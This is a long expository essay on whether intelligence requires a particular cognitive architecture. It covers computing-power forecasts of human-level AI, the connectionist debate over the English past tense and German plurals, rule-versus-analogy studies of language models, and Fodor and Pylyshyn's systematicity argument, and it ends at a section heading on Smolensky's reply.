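# Does intelligence need a specific cognitive architecture? The cognitive scientists' case against forecasts from computing power

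## What did forecasts from computing power claim, and what did cognitive scientists deny?

A forecast from computing power predicts when machines will match human intelligence by comparing how many operations (elementary calculations) a brain performs per second with how many a computer of a given price will perform in a given year. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind between the late 1980s and the 2000s. Both expected computers to match the brain on this measure early in the twenty-first century.

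Cognitive scientists study how minds represent and process information. Three of them, Douglas Hofstadter, Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, thought the comparison was irrelevant. They argued that calculations produce intelligence only under the right cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of a mind or program: its kinds of memory, its forms of representation and the processes that act on them. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and is used in later processing.

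### Networks, training and symbols

Much of the dispute concerns neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a new number that depends on the total.

A network with random weights outputs noise. To train it, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example. After millions of these steps, the network may handle cases that weren't in its training data. No programmer has written a rule for the task, and whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights.

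A large language model is a very large network first trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training raises the probability of the piece that actually came next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and reason.

Older AI programs worked mainly with symbols, which are discrete tokens that keep their identity when rules combine them with other tokens. In "x + 2 = 9", the letter x is a symbol. It is also a variable, a slot that can hold any number, and temporarily attaching the value 7 to it is called variable binding. The rule for solving the equation works the same way whatever numbers fill the slots. A neural network represents things as patterns of activity across many units and has no obvious slots. Connectionists hold that such networks can explain minds without explicit rules or symbols.

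### Two estimates of the brain

Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay of 2001, took the brain to have 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each. He assumed that the calculating happens mostly in the connections, at 200 calculations per second in each. The sum is then

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

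To compare machines with the brain, he plotted how much speed $1,000 had bought in 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. For the years after 2000, his curve counts the simple calculations of a neural network, which he reckoned were at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor, so the forecast already assumed one kind of program. He expected supercomputers to reach the brain's figure by 2010. The essay gives two dates for a $1,000 machine, around 2020 and around 2023.

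Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina because engineers had already learned to copy what this nervous tissue does. About a million fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or motion in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina took about a billion instructions per second (10⁶ × 10 × 100). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied 10⁹ by 10⁵ to estimate that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

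The multiplier is the least certain part of this calculation. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³.

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, but if speed per dollar doubles every year, computers make up that difference in less than eight years. The same arithmetic weakens the common criticism that such figures are too low. In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the neurobiologist Steven Rose objected that brains also compute through genetic, hormonal and other processes, so their true capacity may be many orders of magnitude higher. If the doubling continued, even a millionfold error would only delay Kurzweil's forecast by twenty years, without refuting it.

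### What the number leaves out

A processor performs as many operations per second when it counts to a billion over and over as when it does something useful. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a way to evaluate chess positions as well as speed. As the philosopher John Searle described it in a review of Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, the machine examined 200 million positions per second and then scored each final position. The scoring formula, which programmers had to devise, weighed about 8,000 factors by IBM's account. If it had given every position the same score, Deep Blue would have examined just as many positions but had no basis for choosing between moves.

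Moravec's estimate depends on the same distinction. His figure of 100 instructions per detection assumes a well-written program, and he said that his figure for the whole brain, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, assumed "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Such programs existed for the retina but not for the parts of the brain that follow a conversation or plan a journey, so 10¹⁴ is the speed needed to run a program that nobody had written.

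Both forecasters recognized this. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in a talk for the website Edge, *The Singularity*, he granted that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". In his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he ranked software above hardware in importance and expected engineers to have largely mastered it by 2029. Each man needed a reason to think that the software would be ready on time.

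Kurzweil's reason was that engineers would copy the software from the brain, and that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the forecasting research group AI Impacts reconstructed this argument from his 2005 book. It found that Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain grows fast, but never measures that growth in years or compares it with the growth of hardware, so the reader cannot tell whether the software will be ready when the hardware is.

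In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued from the history of his own field that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Robotics had been stuck for two decades with computers that ran a million instructions per second. When workstations a hundred times faster arrived in the 1990s, robots began to manage tasks such as driving long distances at speed. He concluded that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". He still allowed for a delay between the hardware and robots that could use it to match people. He expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he spoke of robots starting to rival human intelligence by 2050.

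He also thought the programs would come from big computers "at the factory", which would work through large sets of training examples under human supervision. The makers would then copy the result into any number of cheaper robots. Companies now produce language models in roughly this way.

### The objection

For its 2008 report, *IEEE Spectrum* also asked ten scientists and technologists whether they expected a singularity, the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people begin designing their own successors, leading to runaway progress. According to one blog summary, *The Singularity* (2008), only three of the ten thought it would happen within 70 years. In the *Spectrum* report, Hofstadter said it "might happen someday" but doubted that it would in the next couple of centuries, because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than the people predicting it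 assumed.

Pinker saw no reason at all to believe Kurzweil's forecast. He listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which people had vividly imagined in his childhood and which never came. He added, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." The list is the weaker objection, because Kurzweil had offered a measured trend rather than an imagined future. The remark about processing power does address the forecast's missing premise, but Kurzweil could agree with it, and in effect already had. To weaken the forecast, a critic had to say what was needed besides processing power and why it would be slow to arrive.

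Marcus came closer to doing so in November 2012. Kurzweil had recently published his account of the brain's software, the pattern recognition theory of mind, which treats the neocortex as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Marcus reviewed it for The New Yorker as "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind", and soon afterwards discussed his criticisms with the interviewer Danaylov (2012), in *Gary Marcus on AI*. In the same month he made definite, testable claims about architecture when he wrote about neural networks with many layers, which were then beginning to win contests. Marcus (2012), in *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, called them only part of what an intelligent machine needs. He wrote that they lacked ways of representing causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and any obvious means of logical inference. He also expected them to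 have trouble acquiring abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to".

Pinker returned to the subject in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had reopened the question of whether size matters. He argued that intelligence is a set of mechanisms that do particular things in particular ways, so speeding it up is of limited use. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so finding a good one depends on looking in the right region. If every further yes-or-no choice in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a machine a thousand times faster gets through only about ten more choices in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

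Aaronson, who had used the example of a simulated Einstein running at a thousand times normal speed, replied that such a machine would already have Einstein's gift for looking in the right region. The two men disagreed about how much the extra speed would achieve, but neither thought it could replace that gift.

In the comments below the debate, a reader asked Aaronson why he had not foreseen the rise of neural networks. He answered that he had known Kurzweil's thesis and thought it "one of the stupidest theses I'd ever heard". He used to explain that computing cycles were useless without a research effort to work out what to do with them, which might take centuries or millennia. By 2022 he believed that the thesis "contained more rightness than almost anyone imagined back in 2000", though he also credited new ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Pinker conceded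 in the same exchange that such networks had shown his intuitions about what training on a massive scale could do to be wrong.

The blog post *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) made less of the surprise. It compared AI to a string of 10,000 Christmas lights that stays dark until every bulb works. In this comparison, GPT-3 had replaced some bad bulbs, but nobody knew how many were left.

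### Four claims in one objection

Kurzweil's critics did not dispute that a machine could think. Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that the brain's cognitive feats can be explained in physical terms. Hofstadter allowed that it could happen "someday", and Marcus wanted to build intelligent machines by combining neuroscience and psychology. Searle, in The New York Review of Books, accepted for the sake of argument everything Kurzweil said about the growth of computing power, but denied that computation alone could ever amount to a conscious mind, just as a simulated stomach cannot digest pizza. A machine's success at a task could therefore never prove Searle wrong, but it could prove Pinker or Marcus at least partly wrong. Which part depends on what they meant by saying that processing power is not enough, a statement that covers four separate claims.

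**Operations need the right organisation.** Everyone named so far, including Kurzweil and Moravec, held this view. It is close to a truism, and a working neural network cannot refute it, because any network that works is suitably organised by definition. A believer in computing power can accept it and reply that training finds the organisation.

**The organisation must include symbols and variables.** This is mainly Marcus's claim. Pinker leaned the same way in the 2022 debate, where he mentioned adding mechanisms such as a knowledge database and reasoning over propositions as an alternative to ever larger networks. Hofstadter did not share this view and looked for the core of thought in fluid concepts and analogy. The dispute is about what a network will actually learn and what human minds do. It is not about what networks can compute in principle, since, as Searle noted, a symbol-manipulating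 machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

**Much of the organisation must be innate.** Innate structure is organisation present before learning, put there by evolution in an animal or by the designer in a machine. Pinker and Marcus both argued for a good deal of it. According to the blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), the computer scientist Eric Baum held that evolution has compressed a huge amount of information into brains and genes, and that AI would somehow have to repeat the process. If so, forecasts from computing power should count the computation evolution used to produce a brain, which is vastly more than the brain itself performs in a second.

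Moravec argued for the other side. An insect's genome has room to specify every connection among its hundred thousand neurons, but the human genome holds only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. He therefore pictured the human brain as largely uniform blocks shaped by learning. The human genome is too small to specify every connection, but a few billion bits is several hundred megabytes, enough for a detailed general plan. His argument does not show how detailed that plan is.

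**Intelligence must be tied to senses and a body.** Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was the main advocate of this view in the *Spectrum* report. His work on robot insects had persuaded him that AI systems need to be coupled to bodies, and his list of abilities for a true general intelligence includes the manual dexterity of a six-year-old as well as the language of a four-year-old. Pinker and Marcus did not rely on this argument. Pinker pointed out that GPT-3 made sense of its training text with no social or perceptual context, whereas hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio and television. He meant this as evidence that children and GPT-3 learn language differently, but it also suggests that a machine may not need what a child needs.

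Pinker himself made this distinction in 2022, when he wrote that it is a question for cognitive science whether people think the way a neural network does, and a question for engineers whether enlarging networks is the way to build better AI. An aeroplane flies without working like a bird. The claims that intelligence needs symbols, innate structure or a body can each be true of people and false of machines, and one can be false while the others are true. For instance, if a model trained only on text reasons well, that counts against the need for a body, but it doesn't weaken the case for symbols if the model turns out to have developed symbols of its own.

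## Can a network learn the English past tense without rules?

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, and people do this even with verbs they have never heard. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko taught young children invented verbs such as "rick" and found that they tended to say "ricked" as the past tense. The children could not have memorised "ricked", so they seemed to know a rule with a variable in it: take any verb and add -ed. About 180 English verbs are irregular. A few stand alone, such as go/went, but many belong to families such as sing/sang, ring/rang and drink/drank, which look more like memories grouped by sound than forms produced by a rule.

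The English past tense became the main test of the claim that a mind needs symbols and variables, because it is a simple task in which regular verbs seem to follow a rule and irregular verbs seem to be memorized. If a network without symbols or variables could learn both kinds of verb, the rule might be only a linguist's description of what speakers do.

By 2018, networks could produce the correct past tense of regular verbs, including verbs outside their training data. Most of the evidence so far suggests that they don't make the same mistakes as people or prefer the same past-tense forms for invented verbs.

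Children's mistakes are clues to what they have learned. A child may at first say "went" and "came" correctly, then start saying "goed" and "comed", which adults almost never say, and later return to the correct forms. Psychologists call these mistakes overregularization, and they call the fall and recovery in accuracy U-shaped learning. The usual explanation was that the child had discovered the rule of adding "-ed" and was applying it too widely.

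### The 1986 model

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered a different explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. They built a neural network that took in the sounds of a verb and output the sounds of its past tense. It had no rule, no list of exceptions and no label marking a verb as regular or irregular.

Verbs vary in length, but the network had a fixed number of input units, so the two psychologists coded each verb as a set of overlapping sound triples. The sounds in "came" are k, a long a, and m. With # for the edge of a word, its triples are #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#. A language with 35 sounds has 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, and connecting that many inputs to as many outputs would take about two billion weights, far too many for their computers. They therefore replaced each triple with 16 cruder ones made of features, such as "stop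 consonant, vowel, nasal consonant". This left 460 input units and 460 output units, connected by a single layer of 211,600 weights, one for each pair of input and output units.

Each output unit switched on with a probability that rose with the total of the weights from the active input units. During training, the program raised each of those weights by one if the output unit was off when it should have been on, and lowered each by one if the unit was on when it should have been off.

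Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 passes. The network immediately got worse at the common irregular verbs. Until about the thirtieth pass, overregularized forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

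Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs to show why this happens. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The network has to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so that 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. One of the 18 possible patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays the same. When the network is trained on only the exception and one regular pattern, it learns both, because neither is yet more regular than the other. When it is then trained on all 18 patterns, 17 of them push the weights towards swapping, and the network starts to swap 7 with 8 in the exception too. Once it makes few errors on the regular patterns, those patterns change the weights little, and the corrections from the exception slowly build up until the network gets it right.

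The weights therefore behave as if they followed a rule, though no rule is written anywhere in the network. Rumelhart and McClelland compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. Their network also reproduced some finer details of children's speech. For instance, preschool children often leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged, as if they all worked like "hit", and the network tended to do the same.

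### How well it handled new verbs

The two psychologists then tested the network on 86 less common verbs that were not in its training. It got more than 90% of the individual sound features right. But a word with 90% of its features right may still be the wrong word, so they also let the network assemble whole words freely.

The correct past tense was the network's only strong answer for 48 of the 72 regular verbs in this test, or 67%. For another 12 it was one of several strong answers, for six only wrong answers were strong, and for the last six, including "jump" and "warm", no answer was strong enough to count. Some of the wrong answers were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mailed", "toureder" for "toured" and "squawked" for "squatted". The network did better than a plain -ed rule on a few unfamiliar irregular verbs, producing answers such as "clung" and "wept".

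Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the children in Berko's study had given the regular ending to only 51% of her invented verbs. But they conceded that people were unlikely to say "membled".

For most of the study, the researchers gave the network a few candidate words, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and measured how well each matched its output, rather than letting it assemble words freely. Even so, training took 260 hours of computer time. They estimated that free assembly throughout would have taken more than three years.

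### Pinker and Prince's objections

Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*, a long analysis of the model. They called the model a "tour de force" because it was precise enough to test in detail, but argued that it failed as an account of English and of how children learn it.

Some of their objections concern the sound triples. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) repeat two of their examples in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight), which contain exactly the same set of triples, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triple in common, so the network treated them as unrelated, even though neighbouring sounds often swap places as languages develop, as when "brid" became "bird".

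Homophones raise a deeper problem. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". A network that receives only the sound has to give both verbs the same past tense. A speaker must know which verb is meant to choose the right form, so the past tense depends on the verb as well as its sound.

Pinker and Prince also objected that the network could easily learn patterns found in no human language, such as reversing every word, so that "brag" becomes "garb". The model therefore did not explain why languages have the rules they do.

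Pinker and Prince's most damaging point about children was that the U-shaped curve came from a change in the verbs used for training. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first ten verbs and 80% of the full set of 420. Rumelhart and McClelland had justified the change by arguing that children first learn the past tenses of a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and that their vocabulary then grows very quickly. But according to the studies Pinker and Prince cited, the proportion of regular verbs in the speech children hear stays constant, and children's early vocabulary is not weighted towards irregular verbs.

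None of this shows that every network must fail, although Pinker and Prince blamed many of the faults on connectionist architecture. They did not object to "implementational connectionism", in which a network carries out symbol manipulation as a computer's circuits carry out a program. They rejected "eliminative connectionism", the view that networks do without symbols and that rules only roughly summarize how the networks behave. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn drew the same distinction that year in an argument about how thoughts combine.

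### Words and rules

Pinker proposed in *Words and Rules* that the past tense depends on two mechanisms. Irregular forms are words stored in an associative memory, where similar-sounding words reinforce one another. This is why they come in families and why people sometimes extend a family to a new verb. Regular forms come from a rule that adds -ed to any verb. An irregular form retrieved from memory blocks the rule, but if a child fails to retrieve "went" in time, the rule applies and the child says "goed".

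The memory in this theory could be a network much like the 1986 model. That narrowed the dispute to whether producing regular forms such as "walked" takes a separate mechanism.

*Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (Gary Marcus, Pinker, Ullman and colleagues, 1992) analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from recordings of 83 children. Errors like "goed" were relatively rare and occurred at a constant rate, which was unrelated to the proportion of regular verbs in the speech of the children or their parents. This pattern would be expected if the errors are lapses of memory, and it counts against the 1986 explanation that an influx of regular verbs causes them.

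The low error rate is weaker evidence against networks in general, since another network might also make few such errors. The average also hides large differences between children. One closely studied boy, Abe, made these errors much more often than most. Children also sometimes keep getting a verb wrong after saying it correctly hundreds of times, which should seldom happen if a well-remembered form blocks the rule.

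English could not settle whether the past tense requires a rule, because -ed is both the supposed rule and by far the most common pattern. A network that just extends the most frequent pattern will look as if it had a rule. In German plurals, the supposed rule, adding -s, is not the most common pattern. None of the five main plural endings covers a majority of nouns, and -s appears on only about 4% of them. Yet Germans put -s on surnames, acronyms and recent borrowings, all of which fit poorly with the rest of the vocabulary.

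In 1995 Marcus, Pinker and three colleagues argued that -s is the default German plural, the ending speakers use when they remember no similar noun. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez, 2020) describes the 1995 test, in which 48 people rated plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half the nouns rhymed with real ones, as "Bral" does with "Fall", and half were strange, such as "Plaupf". The -s plural got the top rating for two of the 12 rhyming nouns and seven of the 12 strange ones. This behaviour should be hard for a network to learn, because -s is rare and the nouns that take it do not resemble one another.

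### The connectionist replies

Virginia Marchman and Kim Plunkett set out to find which features of the training data produce childlike errors. In *Token Frequency and Phonological Predictability in a Pattern Association Network* (1989), they studied how the results depend on how often each verb appears and how well its sound predicts its past tense. In 1991 they trained networks on a fixed set of artificial verbs, with no sudden influx of regular ones. The networks still alternated between correct and overregularized forms of individual irregular verbs before settling down. They argued that children do the same, and that the textbook account of a single large dip in accuracy is oversimplified.

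This answered the complaint that a network makes such errors only when its training data are arranged to produce them, though the artificial verbs were much simpler than English ones. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) tested the effect outside language by training networks on numerical problems with a known regular pattern and known exceptions. The networks learned the exceptions early and then overregularized them, most strongly when the exceptions were rare. U-shaped learning therefore needs neither a rule nor words. The effect varied with the kind of regular pattern, however, so training a network does not automatically produce it.

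In 2002 McClelland and the neuropsychologist Karalyn Patterson argued against a uniform rule. They reasoned that a symbolic rule should appear suddenly in a child's speech and apply to every verb regardless of its sound or meaning. The evidence they reviewed showed that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that both sound and meaning affect it. The gradual learning is weaker evidence against a rule, because a child could discover a rule in a day and take months to use it reliably. The effects of sound and meaning are harder to reconcile with a rule that applies to anything labelled a verb.

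Studies of brain damage at first seemed to support separate mechanisms for regular and irregular verbs, because some patients have trouble with one kind and some with the other. Kirov and Cotterell note that later researchers questioned those results. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate, but found that the model's core ideas had spread through the study of language and shifted attention to the statistics of language.

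### Networks that produce the right forms

Kirov and Cotterell reopened the question with a type of network originally designed for machine translation. An encoder reads the verb's sounds one at a time and builds a representation of each sound in its context. A decoder then outputs the past tense one sound at a time, drawing on the relevant representations. The network can therefore handle verbs of different lengths and distinguish "slit" from "silt", which have the same sounds in a different order, without using sound triples.

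The network trained on 80% of a set of 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and the rest were divided into two sets for testing. It was given no information about phonetics. After 100 passes through the training verbs, it got 99.8% of them right, counting both regular and irregular verbs. On the final test set, it got 98.9% of the unseen regular verbs right. Errors like "membled" no longer appeared, and the few mistakes on regular verbs were single wrong vowels, such as "drooled" for "drawled".

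The network got only 28.6% of the unseen irregular verbs right, but this is hardly a fault. Its only kind of mistake on these verbs was to give them a regular ending, as in "throwed", which a person who had never heard "threw" would probably do too. The few it got right included "retold" and "withdrew", whose base verbs it had seen, and "slung", which resembles "clung".

For comparison, Kirov and Cotterell ran a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules. It got every unseen regular verb right but no irregular verb, not even those in its training data. The network, by contrast, had learned both kinds of verb with a single mechanism, which is what Rumelhart and McClelland had hoped to show.

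Homophones remain a problem, since this network also receives only sounds. Kirov and Cotterell suggested adding a label to the input to identify the verb, and pointed out that the rule learner Pinker and Prince had proposed would need one too. Homophones are less of a problem for a large language model, because the spelling and the surrounding sentence show which verb is meant.

Large language models now routinely write correct English past tenses, but they depend on having enough text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which models and native speakers formed the plurals of 30 invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is. If a learner had extracted the rule from a modest sample, its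 accuracy should depend more on the grammar than on the number of speakers.

### Whether they do it as people do

Kirov and Cotterell also compared their network with people. Albright and Hayes had asked 24 English speakers for the past tenses of invented verbs such as "rife", which might become "rifed" or "rofe". The correlation between the network's probabilities and the people's choices was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. The rule-learning program's correlations were 0.35 and 0.36.

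The network's lead did not hold up in repeated runs. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same kind of network 20 times with different random starting weights, using two versions of the verb list. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but on the invented verbs their correlation with people's choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. The 2018 figures were at or above the top of what the method usually gives.

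Perhaps each copy of the network should count as one speaker, since people also differ. Corkery and colleagues therefore trained 50 copies and pooled their answers. The correlation was then 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The rule-learning program came closest in six of the eight comparisons with people's answers and ratings.

The network matched people more closely when training stopped after ten passes instead of 100, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50, but it then got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right. After enough training to handle real verbs as adults do, it no longer handled invented verbs the way adults do. The rule program matched people better on invented verbs but could not produce "went".

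That program's success does not vindicate Pinker's theory. The program infers many overlapping rules from the verbs it is trained on, each with a confidence score based on how reliably it works for the verbs it covers. People's answers also varied by degree for both regular and irregular forms, which a single rule that treats all verbs alike does not predict.

McCurdy and colleagues tested the encoder-decoder network on German plurals. They first asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of the 24 invented nouns from the 1995 study, all presented as neuter. They then trained 25 copies of the network on real German nouns. On average, the copies gave the correct plural for 88.8% of the real nouns they had not seen in training. The table gives the percentage of answers with each plural ending for the invented nouns.

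| Ending | People, rhyming nouns | People, strange nouns | Network, rhyming nouns | Network, strange nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 |
| -(e)n | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| -er | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| -s | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The participants' answers undermine the claim that -s is the default German plural. Participants used -s slightly more for strange nouns, but still only 6.4% of the time. They also used -(e)n more for those nouns, and it was already much more common. An earlier study with 585 participants had also found much less -s than expected. The 1995 ratings for -s may have been high because some of the sentences used the invented words as surnames, which take -s anyway.

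Marcus and Pinker's account of German speakers was wrong, but the network still failed in the way they had predicted. When a noun was strange, people used -(e)n and -s more often, whereas the network relied even more on -e, the most common ending for nouns of that kind.

Newer networks still generalize differently from people. In some Spanish verbs, the "I" form of the present tense shares an unusual stem with the subjunctive, as in "pongo" (I put) and "ponga", but not with the other present-tense forms. In an earlier experiment, researchers showed 107 Spanish speakers two forms of invented verbs and asked for a third. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) found that transformers applied the irregular pattern too widely, while people underlearned it. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) used the same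 test on models that process words letter by letter, and found that they learned the pattern but none generalized it as people do.

### Rule or analogy in language models

These experiments used small networks trained only on word forms. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) asked whether a full language model chooses endings for new words by rule or by analogy with words it has stored. They chose GPT-J because its training text is public, so they could train a rule-based program and an analogy-based program on the same words.

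The task was to turn adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, but those in -ive and -ous vary. The researchers invented 50 adjectives of each type. For "pepulative", the rule program chose "pepulativity" because -ity is the most reliable ending after -tive. The analogy program adds up the influence of similar words. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the version that counts every occurrence chose "pepulativeness". GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness".

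The two programs made identical predictions for -able and -ish, so those suffixes can't be used to tell which method GPT-J uses. For -ous, the analogy program matched GPT-J's choice 70.3% of the time, and the better rule program matched it 65.7%. For -ive, the rates were 68.8% and 66.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument concerns regular words. If a rule builds "selfishness" afresh each time, GPT-J's confidence in the word should not depend on how often it occurred in training. But GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones for all ten adjective endings they examined, and they concluded that it handles none of them by rule. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J stores regular words, but a system could store the words it was trained on and still use a rule for new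 ones. New adjectives in -ish can't settle the question, because rule and analogy give the same answer for them.

The comparison with people is clearer, though the test was small. Twenty-two English speakers chose between the two endings for the same invented adjectives. GPT-J matched their majority choice for 63.2% of the adjectives in -ive and 50.3% of those in -ous. GPT-4, a much stronger model released in 2023, matched it less often, for 44% and 40%. A simple analogy program that counted each word once, however often it occurred, reached 76% and 64%. Hofmann and colleagues think that people rely on how many different words follow a pattern, whereas language models depend on how often each word appears.

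All these studies infer the mechanism from a model's answers. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tests it more directly, using the choice between "a" and "an". A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers that tracks the sound determining the article. They created 500 artificial words by making up lists of numbers similar to those of real words, then set each list's value along that direction to a chosen amount. They put each artificial word into a Chinese sentence and had the model translate the sentence into English, starting from "I saw".

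Varying the amount strongly shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all three models tested. The models could not have memorised the article for these words, because the words were artificial. The versions of each word differed only along that one direction, so the choice did not depend only on overall resemblance to stored words. A single feature that affects the outcome for any word that has it works much like the condition in a rule, although its influence here is a matter of degree. A language model may therefore use something close to a rule for "a" and "an" while choosing between -ity and -ness mainly by analogy.

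## Can a network without symbols combine familiar ideas in new ways?

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity and used it to argue against connectionism. They concluded that the mind works by manipulating symbols, and that a neural network could at most be the machinery that carries out the manipulation.

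Networks have since learned to recombine familiar words accurately, in one experiment about as well as people. But they still fail on some combinations very similar to ones they get right, and nobody has shown that a trained network has to be systematic.

### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn began with the older argument from productivity, which they credited mainly to the linguist Noam Chomsky. People can understand "John loves Mary", "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", "Sue doubts that Bill thinks that John loves Mary" and so on without limit. A finite brain can't store endlessly many thoughts, so it must build them from parts.

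In practice people soon lose track of such sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory and attention, since people do better with more time or a pencil and paper. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who had built the past-tense network, denied that unlimited capacity was essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn could avoid this disagreement by arguing from systematicity, because it concerns only short, ordinary thoughts.

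Fodor and Pylyshyn compared learning a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the phrase for "John loves Mary" without knowing how to say "Mary loves John", but native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought doesn't have them either. They were "prepared to bet" that the same is true of animals. If an animal could pick out the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, it could also learn to pick out the one where the triangle is larger.

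Symbols would explain why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbolic system represents the first thought as loves(John, Mary), so it already has the three parts and the way of arranging them that it needs to build loves(Mary, John). Each part must also mean the same thing in both thoughts. This is part of compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Idioms are exceptions, since knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand "kick the bucket".

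The same structure would explain some simple reasoning. A symbolic system can infer "John loves Mary" from "John loves Mary and Bill hates Mary" by detaching one part, and this works whatever the parts are about.

In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a unit or a group of units stands for the whole thought that John loves Mary. Such a network can therefore represent that thought without being able to represent the thought that Mary loves John. Breaking the thought into features such as "John-as-lover" and "Mary-as-beloved" doesn't help, because "John-as-lover" and "John-as-beloved" are features with no part in common.

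A designer could always add the missing unit, or just as easily leave it out. Connectionism therefore allows minds that can think one of these thoughts but not the other, although no such minds seem to exist. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that would rule out such minds, and symbols were the only one they knew of.

Like Pinker and Prince, they had "no objection at all" to networks that implement symbol manipulation, but such a network would not be a new theory of thought. In *Systematicity redux*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin (2009) presented this as a dilemma for connectionists. Their theory is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and if it does so by implementing symbols, it is not an alternative to a symbolic theory.

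### Smolensky's reply

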